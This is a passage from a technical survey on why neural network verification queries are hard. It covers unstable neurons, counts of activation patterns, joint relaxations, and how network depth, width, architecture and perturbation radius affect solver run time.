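Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, treat instability as one source of difficulty among several. They propose a Difficulty Profile, a set of five numbers that anyone can estimate for a query without running a complete verifier. Let m(x) be the correct class's score minus the highest rival score at input x. The gradient of m lists how fast m changes with each input value. The five components are:

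- The minimum margin M, the smallest m(x) among a sample of inputs from the region. It can overestimate the true margin but never underestimate it.
- The interval gap, (M − L)/(|M| + η), where L is the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives for the margin and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
- The unstable fraction, the share of neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable.
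- Local-region complexity, the logarithm of the number of different gradients found in the sample, after scaling and rounding. In a ReLU network the gradient changes only when some neuron changes phase or another rival class takes the lead.
- The effective gradient dimension, the sample average of (|g₁| + … + |g_d|)² / (g₁² + … + g_d² + η), where g₁ to g_d are the entries of the gradient. It is about 1 if m depends on a single input and about r if it depends equally on r inputs.

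Troxell and colleagues also considered the number of unstable neurons but replaced it with the fraction to adjust for network size. Across Tjeng and colleagues' eleven networks, the fraction correlates better than the count with the mean number of nodes (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.41) but much worse with mean time (0.05 and 0.67). A likely reason is that run time includes computing bounds, which takes longer for larger networks, and dividing by size removes information about size.

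To test the profile, they built 225 queries that are safe by mathematical proof, so a timeout on one of them always means that the verifier failed to prove something true. Of these queries, 57 use networks with attention layers or polynomial activations instead of plain ReLU networks. They added 90 queries from MNIST FC and 30 from Oval21, then ran five verifiers on all 345, with time limits of 600 seconds for the constructed queries and 360 seconds for the others.

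Troxell and colleagues scored each component by its AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value of the component than a randomly chosen solved query. A component with no predictive value scores 0.5. But the components also interact. When they grouped queries by both unstable fraction and effective gradient dimension, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate as long as the gradient dimension was small. They suggest that a solver can quickly isolate the sensitive part of the input when the margin depends on only a few inputs.

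The scores pool very different queries, most of them from constructions that each target a particular weakness, so another mix could rank the components differently. The effective gradient dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, so comparing it across benchmarks needs care. Troxell and colleagues point to seven Oval21 queries that at most two verifiers could solve, all with an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST FC. No MNIST FC query could have reached 1,000, because the digit images have only 784 inputs. A high interval gap can come from loose bounds or from a sampled margin close to zero, because the measure divides by that margin.

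### What the count leaves out

Some of the constructed queries show how much the size of the errors matters. In one family, the rival scores are sums of ReLUs whose pre-activations are all zero at the centre of the region, so each of these neurons is unstable at any positive radius. If their pre-activations range from −r to r, each neuron has a gap of r/2. Multiplying the weights by 100 then makes every gap 100 times as large without changing the number of unstable neurons. Troxell and colleagues found that verifiers slowed down or timed out on this family as the interval gap grew, even though the sampled gradient never changed.

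Another family consists of convolutional networks in which every layer shrinks the effect of a perturbation by a fixed factor. The settings were chosen to make between 10% and 70% of the neurons unstable, but all five verifiers solved all 50 queries. Because the perturbation shrinks, the later neurons have narrow ranges, so their gaps are small even when they are unstable.

The margin can matter even more. The artificial family from the previous section needs an exponential search, although the relaxation at the root already gives a lower bound of exactly zero. Adding 0.01 to the output doesn't change the bounds of any hidden neuron, so the unstable count stays the same. The margin barely changes, but the root bound rises to 0.01 and the solver finishes without splitting.

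The count of unstable neurons also leaves out dependence between them, which affects how many combinations of phases can occur. ReluSplitter's two new neurons always have opposite phases, except at z = τ, where both output zero. Together they allow two useful cases instead of four, and a solver that detected the pattern could merge them back into the original neuron and undo the slowdown. Troxell and colleagues use a related idea in queries where at least one neuron in each pair must be active. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both to be inactive.

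Finally, the count doesn't reflect where the unstable neurons are. Errors in early layers can make later neurons unstable, as in the small network of the previous section, whereas an error in the last hidden layer affects only the output. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) give another reason why it matters which neurons are unstable in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They study incomplete verifiers that save time by reusing part of one proof for many related queries. In the shared part, the verifier must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of the queries. If two queries each have 50 unstable neurons in the shared layer, the shared proof has 50 there when they are the same neurons and 100 when none overlap. With 100, the bounds may become too loose to prove anything, even though each query is easy by itself.

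## How many activation patterns occur in an input region

The upper bound of 2^U counts every way to assign phases to U unstable neurons, including any that no input produces. In the small network used earlier to show how instability spreads, with k = 1.5, the neurons p, q and r all change phase between x = −4 and x = 4, so the bound is eight patterns. As x increases, p becomes active at 0, r at 1.5 and q at 2, and r becomes inactive again at 2.5. These four changes divide the interval into five pieces, each with a different pattern, so no input in the interval produces the other three.

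Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the inputs sharing an activation pattern always form a single convex region, on which the network is linear. Counting the patterns that occur therefore means counting these regions.

### One layer

The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is zero along a hyperplane, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. The neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. With d inputs, n hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

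R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The n − 1 earlier ones cut the newest, which has d − 1 dimensions, into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), and the sum above satisfies this rule. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky (1975). Hyperplanes with random weights reach the maximum.

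Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 nominal patterns. At most 21 of them can occur with one input dimension, 211 with two and 616,666 with ten. With 20 or more input dimensions, all of them can occur.

In a verification query, only the hyperplanes of unstable neurons pass through the input region, so n is the number of unstable neurons in the layer. The number of activation patterns can be far below the value the formula gives, because many hyperplanes may cross outside the region. If no two cross inside it, n hyperplanes divide it into only n + 1 pieces, whatever the input dimension.

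### Deeper networks

Within a region where no earlier neuron changes phase, a later neuron's boundary is still flat, but it can bend or end where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. A later neuron can therefore change phase several times along a straight line, as r does, and depth can create more patterns than one layer allows.

For a network with a single input, Serra and colleagues found the exact maximum number of patterns. If the layers have n₁ to n_L neurons, with at least three in each, the maximum is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1). They reach it by making each layer compute a zigzag between 0 and 1. With four neurons, the zigzag has five pieces, which meet at 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 and 7/9. Each piece covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the next layer repeats its own zigzag inside each piece, and the number of pieces multiplies. Twenty neurons in four layers of five can produce 6⁴ = 1,296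 patterns this way, compared with 21 in one layer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) used the same repetition with one piece fewer per layer.

For d inputs, Serra and colleagues prove that the number of activation patterns is at most the sum of the products C(n₁, j₁)…C(n_L, j_L) over all whole numbers j₁ to j_L for which each j_l is at most d, at most n_l and at most n_i − j_i for every earlier layer i. The last condition is there because an inactive neuron outputs a constant, so a layer with m active neurons passes on at most m dimensions of variation, and later layers cannot increase that number. The table applies their results to 20 neurons.

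| Inputs | Maximum, one layer of 20 | Maximum, two layers of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 121 |
| 2 | 211 | between 2,016 and 3,136 |
| 10 | 616,666 | at most 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 | at most 616,666 |

Greater depth raises the maximum number of activation patterns when a network has few inputs and lowers it when there are many. Serra and colleagues prove the decrease for any network with layers of equal width and at least as many inputs as neurons.

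### Random and trained networks

These maxima require precisely coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick instead ask how many patterns a random network has on average. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N ≥ d, they prove that the expected number of regions in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(TN)^d / d!

The constant T does not depend directly on depth. If N ≤ d, the bound is 2^N.

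The theorem assumes that the weights and biases (the neurons' constant terms) have continuous distributions. It also assumes that pre-activations do not change too steeply with the input on average, and that the biases are not too concentrated around particular values, even when all other parameters are known. With one input, a new region starts wherever some pre-activation crosses zero. A neuron causes many crossings only if its pre-activation swings repeatedly past the one level set by its bias, and a random bias rarely sets such a level unless the swings are large. Each neuron therefore contributes only a few crossings per unit of length.

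Two conditions limit how far this bound applies to verification. The network must not reuse weights, which excludes convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them. The cube must also exceed a minimum size, and the small boxes used in local robustness queries may well fall below it. Some minimum is needed because the bound shrinks with the cube's volume, but even the smallest cube contains at least one region.

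Training could also break the assumptions, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while networks learned to classify handwritten digits. In planes through the origin and two training images, the count began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, then dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons, a line through the input space crossed roughly 96 regions, about one per neuron. Training on partly random labels, which favours a more complicated function, raised this number only slightly. When they trained a network of the same shape to memorise random points in the plane, the count stayed within a small factor of the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608, compared with a nominal 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

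All these counts are for lines, planes or networks with two inputs, so we can't tell from them how many patterns a box of 784 pixel values contains. Serra and colleagues counted every region over the full range of images, using a mixed-integer solver that lists all solutions, but only for networks with 22 hidden neurons. The slowest configuration took a median of 2.4 × 10⁵, presumably in seconds, which would be almost three days. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimate the number instead. They repeatedly require the number of active neurons in a random group to be odd or even, which removes about half of the remaining patterns each time. If some pattern usually meets r such requirements, there are probably at least about 2^r patterns. This gives a lower bound that holds with a known probability.

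### Why few patterns cannot explain success on images

When the number of inputs is at least U, the one-layer formula gives 2^U, the same as the nominal count. This is often the case for image queries. In all eleven networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the average number of unstable neurons was below the number of inputs. A box, however small, contains all 2^U patterns if the boundaries of U first-layer neurons all pass through its centre and have linearly independent directions. Real image queries may produce far fewer patterns, but none of these results guarantees that.

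With few inputs the reduction is large, but it still leaves too many patterns to examine one by one. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for a random network of that size, N^d/d!, gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns over the whole input space, instead of 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰. A query covers only part of that space, but nnenum solved one in a hundredth of a second, which is too short to examine anything like 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns individually.

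### Nominal patterns, realized patterns and leaves

It is easy to confuse the number of nominal patterns, the number of patterns that some input realizes, and the number of leaves in the search tree that proves the query safe. Together, the leaves must cover every realized pattern, but one leaf can cover many of them and another may cover none.

In the artificial family that needs an exponential search, each of the n inputs has its own neuron, and all 2^n combinations of active and inactive states occur for these neurons. Adding 0.01 to the output does not change the patterns, but the proof then needs only one leaf, which covers all of them.

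Loose bounds have the opposite effect, as in the two-neuron example with a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s). Except at s = 0, only two of the four nominal patterns occur. A solver that recomputes the bounds of b without using the split on a must split twice, and one of its three leaves is the impossible pattern with both neurons active.

### Mutually exclusive pairs

Troxell and colleagues built a family of safe queries around impossible patterns. The neurons come in pairs with pre-activations

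z₁ = γ + t  and  z₂ = γ − t,

where γ is a positive constant and t is a weighted sum of the changes to the input. If t ranges from −T to T and T exceeds γ, both neurons are unstable. But z₁ + z₂ is always 2γ, so at least one neuron in each pair is active. Only the inactive phases exclude each other; near the centre of the region both neurons are active. With P pairs, at most 3^P of the 4^P nominal combinations can occur.

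The network takes the larger output of each pair, which equals γ + |t|, and uses the smallest of these values as the correct class's score. All rival scores are zero, so the margin is γ. The network computes the larger of two numbers v and w as w + ReLU(v − w) and the smaller as v − ReLU(v − w).

For two pairs that depend on different inputs, with γ = 1 and T = 3, interval arithmetic gives each of the four neurons an output range of 0 to 4. These ranges allow both neurons in a pair to output zero. The remaining operations then give a lower bound of −8 on the margin.

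The triangle relaxation also treats the neurons separately, but it excludes this impossible state if the linear program keeps both pre-activations as functions of the same inputs. The constraint y ≥ z then gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2, so the larger output is at least 1. The linear program loses accuracy later, when it compares the larger outputs of the two pairs, r₁ and r₂. Each lies between 1 and 4, so r₁ − r₂ lies between −3 and 3, and the triangle allows ReLU(r₁ − r₂) to be as large as 1.5 when the difference is zero. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is still too low.

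Splitting this last neuron finishes the proof, because the score then equals r₂ in one half and r₁ in the other, and both are at least 1. The network has seven unstable neurons, so it has 128 nominal patterns, of which 24 occur. The proof needs two leaves.

On 14 queries of this type, with a 600-second limit, the verifier PyRAT proved all of them safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. The solvers differ in many other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of how each one handles the pairs. But they show that for some methods the dependence is not an obstacle.

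### Relaxing several neurons together

A small change to the pairs defeats the triangle relaxation too. Troxell and colleagues also built convolutional networks in which two neurons share the same weighted sum s but have different constants, for example

y₁ = ReLU(s + 1)  and  y₂ = ReLU(s − 1).

The difference y₁ − y₂ is never negative, because whenever y₂ is active, y₁ is active and larger. Suppose s ranges from −3 to 3. At s = −1 the separate triangles allow y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 2/3, so the relaxed difference can be −2/3. Over many pairs, such errors can add up to more than a small margin. Each of the five verifiers failed to prove 10 to 15 of the 46 queries in this family.

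A multi-neuron relaxation can recover the lost relation with constraints on several neurons at once. Here the single inequality y₁ ≥ y₂ is enough. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the dependence involves a stable neuron. The larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the relaxed output can reach 1.5. A relaxation that covers both the ReLU and x₂ can add the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which restores the exact maximum of 1. A method that groups only unstable neurons would not improve the bound of 1.5, because this example has only one unstable neuron.

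The computation required grows quickly with group size. An exact joint relaxation of k neurons may have to account for 2^k phase combinations, and a layer with m unstable neurons has C(m, k) possible groups of size k. With 100 unstable neurons, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and treating the whole layer as one group could involve 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Practical solvers therefore use a limited number of small groups. The solver of Ferrari and colleagues must also tune a separate multiplier for every joint constraint in a layer when it computes a bound.

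They measured the effect on the first 100 test images for a residual CIFAR-10 network with ε = 1/255. Without splitting, joint constraints raised the number of verified images from 30 to 39 and the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. With splitting, and the same rule for choosing which neurons to split, the number rose from 42 to 47 while the average time fell from 247 to 213 seconds. Across this network and a more heavily regularised one, joint constraints cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, which outweighed the extra work on each subproblem.

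Joint relaxations can't fully replace splitting. Mao and colleagues prove that even the tightest relaxation of every whole layer leaves an arbitrarily large error on some networks. In their example, two first-layer neurons can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never the midpoint (1, 1), which any convex set containing the other two points must include. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the outputs of the two neurons. The true minimum is 1, but the relaxation allows 0 because it includes (1, 1). The same limit applies to relaxations that span several layers, if they cover only a fixed fraction of the network's depth.

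Mao and colleagues also prove that branch and bound never needs more leaves with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one. They compare leaf counts for the worst order of splits and require exact bounds at every leaf. A verifier can stop earlier, as soon as a bound is positive, so we can't tell from the theorem how many leaves the tighter relaxation would save in practice.

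### Verifiers that visit every region

The number of realized patterns matters most to verifiers that examine regions individually. GeoCert, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts in the region that contains the original input and works outwards. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) describes its steps. The network is linear in each region, so GeoCert can compute the distance to the nearest point there where the predicted class changes. It then considers regions that differ from the current one in the phase of one neuron, and checks whether each shares a boundary with it. Each check is a convex optimisation problem that also gives the distance to that boundary. GeoCert visits the nearest unexplored region next, and stops when that region lies beyond the perturbation radius or beyond the nearest class change found so far.

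This procedure never enters an impossible pattern, but it must check the realized patterns one at a time. To prove a query safe, it must visit every region within the radius. Lim and colleagues bound the running time of such methods by a constant times the number of regions times the time to solve one convex program. GeoCert therefore cannot feasibly verify a query that realizes 2^U patterns when U is large, even if one relaxed bound would prove it safe.

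Lim and colleagues' method, LayerCert, reduces this dependence by exploring the network layer by layer. The first layer divides the input space into large regions, and each further layer subdivides them. Before entering a large region, LayerCert can bound the output over the whole region with intervals or linear functions. If the bound rules out a change of class, it discards the region and all its subdivisions. In the experiments, LayerCert consistently outperformed the version of GeoCert that orders regions by distance alone.

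## How depth, width and architecture change verification time

A solver's run time is roughly the time it spends on bounds before the search, plus the number of nodes it visits times the average time per node. Zhou and colleagues write the worst case as T·K^U, where T is the time to bound one subproblem, U is the number of unstable neurons and K is the number of linear pieces in the activation function (two for a ReLU). Real searches visit far fewer than K^U nodes, but it is still useful to separate node count from time per node. A larger network may be slow to verify because the search needs more nodes or only because each node takes longer.

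### Nodes and time per node

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per node for six methods on twenty ACAS Xu queries. The last column shows how many nodes each method could visit within the two-hour limit.

| Method | Time per node (s) | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer solver with Planet's bounds) | 0.017 | 420,000 |
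| Reluplex | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| reluBaB (splits neurons, recomputes all bounds) | 1.69 | 4,300 |
| BaBSB (splits the input with the best estimated gain) | 1.81 | 4,000 |
| BaB (splits the input with the widest range) | 2.11 | 3,400 |

On the small ACAS Xu networks, doing more computation at each of a few nodes worked better than doing less at each of many. BaBSB solved 98.4% of the 188 queries within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. BaBSB also visited about a tenth as many nodes as BaB, which differs only in how it chooses the input to split.

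Each branch-and-bound node takes longer to process on a larger network. Bunel and colleagues tested two convolutional digit classifiers with the same structure but different sizes, 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. Solving one linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network. For the larger one, the article gives "more than 2 seconds" in one place and more than 5 in another. A one-hour limit therefore allows about 21,000 nodes on the smaller network and fewer than 1,800 on the larger. The article describes this growth as exponential, but two network sizes aren't enough to establish that. The times are also consistent with growth at roughly the square of the number of ReLUs.

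Each node took more computation on the larger network, which changed which method did best. BaBSR, which scores neurons by estimated gain and uses bounds that take less computation, beat MIPplanet on the smaller network's easy queries but lost narrowly on the hardest ones. On the larger network, it was faster throughout. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits, and that runs on the larger network reach the time limit before this happens.

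### What width and depth add

A network with L layers of w neurons has Lw ReLUs and about Lw² weights. Interval arithmetic uses each weight a fixed number of times, so doubling the width quadruples the work, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Linear bound propagation takes more work if the verifier carries bounds back from every layer to the input, because this requires about L²/2 products of w-by-w matrices, or L²w³/2 multiplications. Doubling the width then multiplies the work by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. Graphics processors do much of this in parallel, so actual times can grow more slowly.

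Adding width or depth gives a network more neurons that might be unstable. Depth also loosens the bounds in later layers, because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before.

In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With 25 equally wide inputs and weights of 0.2 or −0.2, the neuron's range is five times as wide as each input's. If the ReLU then cuts off half of it, the width grows by a factor of 2.5 per layer, or about 39 over four layers and 610 over seven. The true ranges usually grow much more slowly, because the neurons in a layer depend on the same network inputs and can't all reach their extremes together.

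Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest counterexample with the distance within which incomplete verifiers could rule out counterexamples, using 100 images and small digit classifiers with two and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best guaranteed distance was less than half the true distance, and the gap was larger for the deeper network. Bunel and colleagues found that loose bounds also slow an exact solver on deep networks. On the six-layer ACAS Xu networks, a mixed-integer solver was much slower with interval bounds than with the tighter bounds from linear programming.

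### Changing one factor at a time

Bunel and colleagues created the PCAMNIST dataset to separate these factors. Its networks classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Principal component analysis turns each image into a list of numbers, ordered by how much of the variation between images they capture, and a network with k inputs receives the first k numbers. The property to verify is that the odd score never exceeds the even score by more than a chosen constant, which sets the margin.

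Bunel and colleagues changed one factor at a time from a base case with 10 inputs, four layers of 25 neurons and a true property with a margin of 1,000. They gave each solver two hours per query.

| Factor | Values | Reported effect on run time |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 | longer with more inputs |
| Neurons per layer | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 | longer with wider layers |
| Layers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | plotted, but no trend stated |
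| Margin | ±1, ±10, ±50, ±100, ±1,000, ±10,000 | longest near zero, for both safe and unsafe queries |

The trends were similar for almost all solvers, which Bunel and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty is intrinsic to the queries. MIPplanet was less consistent, perhaps because its underlying solver, Gurobi, uses different strategies for problems of different sizes.

The paper attributes the effect of width to the larger number of nonlinearities. But the widest network has four times as many ReLUs as the base network and about 14 times as many weights, so each node also takes more work. Without node counts or numbers of unstable neurons, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

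The result for depth is less clear. Neither the 2020 article nor its earlier version, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), draws a conclusion from the plotted run times. The depth sweep also covers a smaller range of network sizes (50 to 175 ReLUs) than the width sweep (40 to 400).

Test accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 96.1% in the width and depth sweeps, so those networks are about equally good at the task. In the input sweep, it rose from 87.3% with five inputs to 98.8% with 500, so those networks differ in accuracy as well as in number of inputs.

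Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from only 27 networks. Fewer still were trained separately, because the margin variants differ only in a constant. The article lists 15 architectures, each trained once, so one unusual training run could distort a trend.

Later evidence on width is mixed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests ESBMC, a general software verifier, on networks with two hidden layers of varying width. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 queries, ten at the smallest width of four neurons per layer. The other six, on wider networks, were all unsafe, so each required only one counterexample.

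In contrast, when Troxell and colleagues widened a single hidden layer from 50 to 500 neurons, α,β-CROWN's average time stayed between 6.1 and 7.9 seconds. However, they tested only five queries per width, and their network used polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, so there were no phases to split. Raising the polynomial degree from 10 to 22 had a much larger effect, and three of five queries timed out.

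### Strongly correlated neurons

The ranking of methods seen on ACAS Xu reverses on a second dataset, TwinStream. Bunel and colleagues gave each network two streams with the same random weights and inputs. The output is the difference between the two streams plus a positive constant m, the margin, so it always equals m. The 81 queries, all safe, cover every combination of three values each for the number of inputs, the number of layers, the width and the margin. No network has more than 250 ReLUs.

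MIPplanet performed best, and the two methods that split inputs, BaBSB and BaB, performed worst. Among the methods that split neurons, reluBaB and BaBSR did worst.

A pair of twin neurons shows why BaBSR has trouble. Suppose both have the same pre-activation z, between −1 and 1. With separate triangle relaxations, their outputs can differ by 0.5 at z = 0, so the lower bound on the network's output is m − 0.5. If the solver splits one neuron but keeps the old bounds for its twin, the error at z = 0 remains in both halves and the bound doesn't improve. If it recomputes the twin's bounds under the new constraint, the twin becomes stable and the bound is exactly m.

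BaBSR estimates the gain from a split as if the other neurons stayed the same, a poor assumption for twins. reluBaB recomputes every bound, but this takes too long. A compromise that recomputes one layer by linear programming and the others by faster methods did better than both. Bunel and colleagues note that networks with random weights, like those in TwinStream, may not represent real ones. Still, the TwinStream results show that dependence between neurons can determine which method works best, even in small networks.

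### Large networks that are easy to verify

Troxell and colleagues built networks that can be arbitrarily large without becoming hard to verify. In their constant-on-box construction, the first part of the network applies

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

to each input x, where the interval from α to β contains every value x can take in the query. Both ReLUs are inactive throughout, so the result is always t. The rest of the network receives a single fixed point, and every neuron in it is stable. The solver only has to run the network once. With 1 to 50 further layers, four verifiers solved all five queries in average times between 3.6 and 5.6 seconds. The fifth, nnenum, didn't support these networks.

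The deep contractive networks described earlier are easy to verify even though many of their neurons are unstable. Each layer multiplies the size of a perturbation by at most λ < 1, so at most λ^D of it remains after D layers. With λ = 0.7 and ten layers, that is less than 3%. The ranges computed by interval arithmetic shrink at the same rate, because the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron limits both their width and the true perturbation. If no other layers come before the contractive ones, interval arithmetic alone proves the property without splitting. Extra depth tightens the bounds in these networks, although it usually loosens them.

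Verification time still varied widely between solvers. On these networks, nnenum averaged 2.0 seconds, α,β-CROWN 61.0 and NeuralSAT 232.4. Since the proofs don't need a search, much of this difference probably comes from how each solver computes bounds and from its fixed overhead.

Large trained networks can also be fast to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 15 seconds per image on a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs. Only 1.8% of the network's neurons were unstable on an average image. The solver visited at most three nodes for 95% of the images and reached the 1,200-second limit on 0.31%.

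This network also misclassified 72.9% of the test images before any perturbation. Each of those images is already a counterexample. If the average includes them, it makes verification look easier than it is for correctly classified images. However, the solver proved that 22.4% of the test images were safe, so it completed many proofs on a network of this size.

Small networks can be much harder to verify than large ones. Troxell and colleagues constructed 31 queries on networks with at most 200 ReLUs, many with a radius very close to the critical radius. None of the five verifiers answered all 31 correctly. Troxell and colleagues left the number of parameters out of their Difficulty Profile because it doesn't separate easy large networks from hard small ones. They also rejected the number of layers, arguing that depth adds difficulty only through effects that other measures capture better.

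They write that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. Tjeng and colleagues already handled a residual network with about 4.1 million weights between its layers of 4,096 and 1,000 units, so this claim alone doesn't show that verifiers now handle larger networks. It also leaves open how many queries a solver can answer on networks with millions of parameters.

### Convolution, shortcuts, pooling and sparse weights

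A convolutional layer can have many neurons but few parameters, because it reuses the same weights across the image. The larger of the two networks Bunel and colleagues use to classify digits has 3,136 neurons but only 272 parameters in its first layer. A fully connected layer with as many neurons would need about 2.5 million weights.

Two adversarially trained networks in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison. Verification took 3.7 seconds per image for a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs and 135.7 seconds for a convolutional network with 4,804. The share of unstable neurons was similar (14% and 11%), so the convolutional network had more unstable neurons mainly because it was larger.

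Convolution also limits how much splitting one neuron can improve the bound. In the larger digit classifier, a first-layer neuron feeds at most 128 of the 1,568 neurons in the second layer. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting neurons in the sparsest layer often did little to improve the bound. BaBSR therefore ignores large convolutional layers with small filters until the estimated gains from splitting elsewhere become small.

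Shortcuts (skip connections) are linear, so they add no unstable neurons. But they combine two paths that depend on the same values, which can loosen interval bounds. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x − ReLU(x) lies between −1 and 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives −2 to 1, while a linear program with the triangle relaxation gives the exact range. The residual network shows that shortcuts need not prevent fast verification. Tjeng and colleagues didn't test the same network without shortcuts, so their results don't show whether shortcuts help.

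Max pooling can make verification harder than average pooling, which is linear. Max pooling outputs the largest value in a group, so a solver may have to consider which value that is. Finding the maximum of four values by comparing them in pairs takes three ReLUs, each of which may be unstable. Tjeng and colleagues' solver first discards values that cannot be the largest, with the same test it uses to eliminate labels.

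The choice of relaxation also matters for max pooling. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxed ReLU form of the maximum allows values up to 1.5, as shown earlier, while Planet's direct constraint, taken alone, allows values up to 2. Pooling caused little trouble in a small collision-prediction network with 59 hidden neurons and a max-pooling layer, for which most solvers answered all 500 queries within about ten seconds. Again, there was no matching network without pooling to compare it with.

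Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of sparse weights more directly. Besides the pruned SDP-trained network described earlier, they tried two more mildly pruned versions. All three pruned versions also have a quarter of their output weights set to zero.

| Hidden-layer weights set to zero | Mean time (s) | Timeouts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original network) | 312.4 | 16.45% | 4.18% |
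| 50% | 196.0 | 10.65% | 4.22% |
| 80% | 69.7 | 3.23% | 4.22% |
| 90% | 22.2 | 0.79% | 4.93% |

Removing 80% of the hidden-layer weights cut the mean verification time by more than three-quarters and barely changed the test error. With 90% removed, the network was less robust, and the solver found counterexamples for 18.0% of the images, up from 14.4%. Part of the final speed-up may therefore come from queries that became unsafe. Training can also produce sparse weights directly, without pruning afterwards.

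### Depth and width with equally many unstable neurons

None of these experiments varies depth and width while keeping the number of unstable neurons fixed, so they can't show whether depth or width matters more in itself.

Theoretical results partly explain how depth and width affect verification time. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that verification remains NP-complete for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, if the number of layers can grow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time when each layer has one neuron. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with depth, not width.

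Their theorem shows only that limiting the width to four doesn't make deep networks easy to verify in the worst case. It doesn't show that width is harmless. The artificial family introduced earlier, which needs an exponential search, requires only one hidden layer. Adding neurons to that layer is all that makes the family hard for solvers that split phases and relax neurons separately.

To isolate the effect of network shape, an experiment would need to match the number of unstable neurons, their distribution across layers, and the margins. It would also need to report the number of branch-and-bound nodes and the time per node separately. The distribution matters because two networks with the same number of unstable neurons could still start with very different bounds, depending on which layers contain them.

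## How input dimension and perturbation radius act

The number of unstable neurons depends on the input region as well as the network. A local robustness query defines this region by how many inputs can change and how far each can move (ε). Raising either widens the range of the pre-activations. The number of inputs also determines whether splitting the input region is practical or the solver has to split neurons instead.

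### When a first-layer neuron is unstable

Consider a first-layer neuron with weights w₁ to w_d and constant b, and let z₀ = w·x₀ + b be its pre-activation at the centre of the region. If input i moves by at most ε, it changes the pre-activation by at most ε|wᵢ|. The inputs vary independently, so they can all move in their worst directions at once. The pre-activation therefore ranges exactly from z₀ − r to z₀ + r, where

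r = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The neuron is unstable exactly when |z₀| < r.

Suppose the weights are independent normal values with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the values of z₀ follow a standard normal distribution. The sum of the |wᵢ| is then about √(2d/π), or 0.8√d, so it grows with the number of inputs even though the individual weights shrink. For a digit image with 784 pixels, r is about 22.3ε. At ε = 0.1, r is 2.23, and about 97% of the neurons are unstable because that share of standard normal values lies within 2.23 of zero. At ε = 0.01, the share is 18%. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the share is only about 14% even at ε = 0.1.

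The share depends only on ε√d in this model, so quadrupling the number of inputs has the same effect as doubling the radius.

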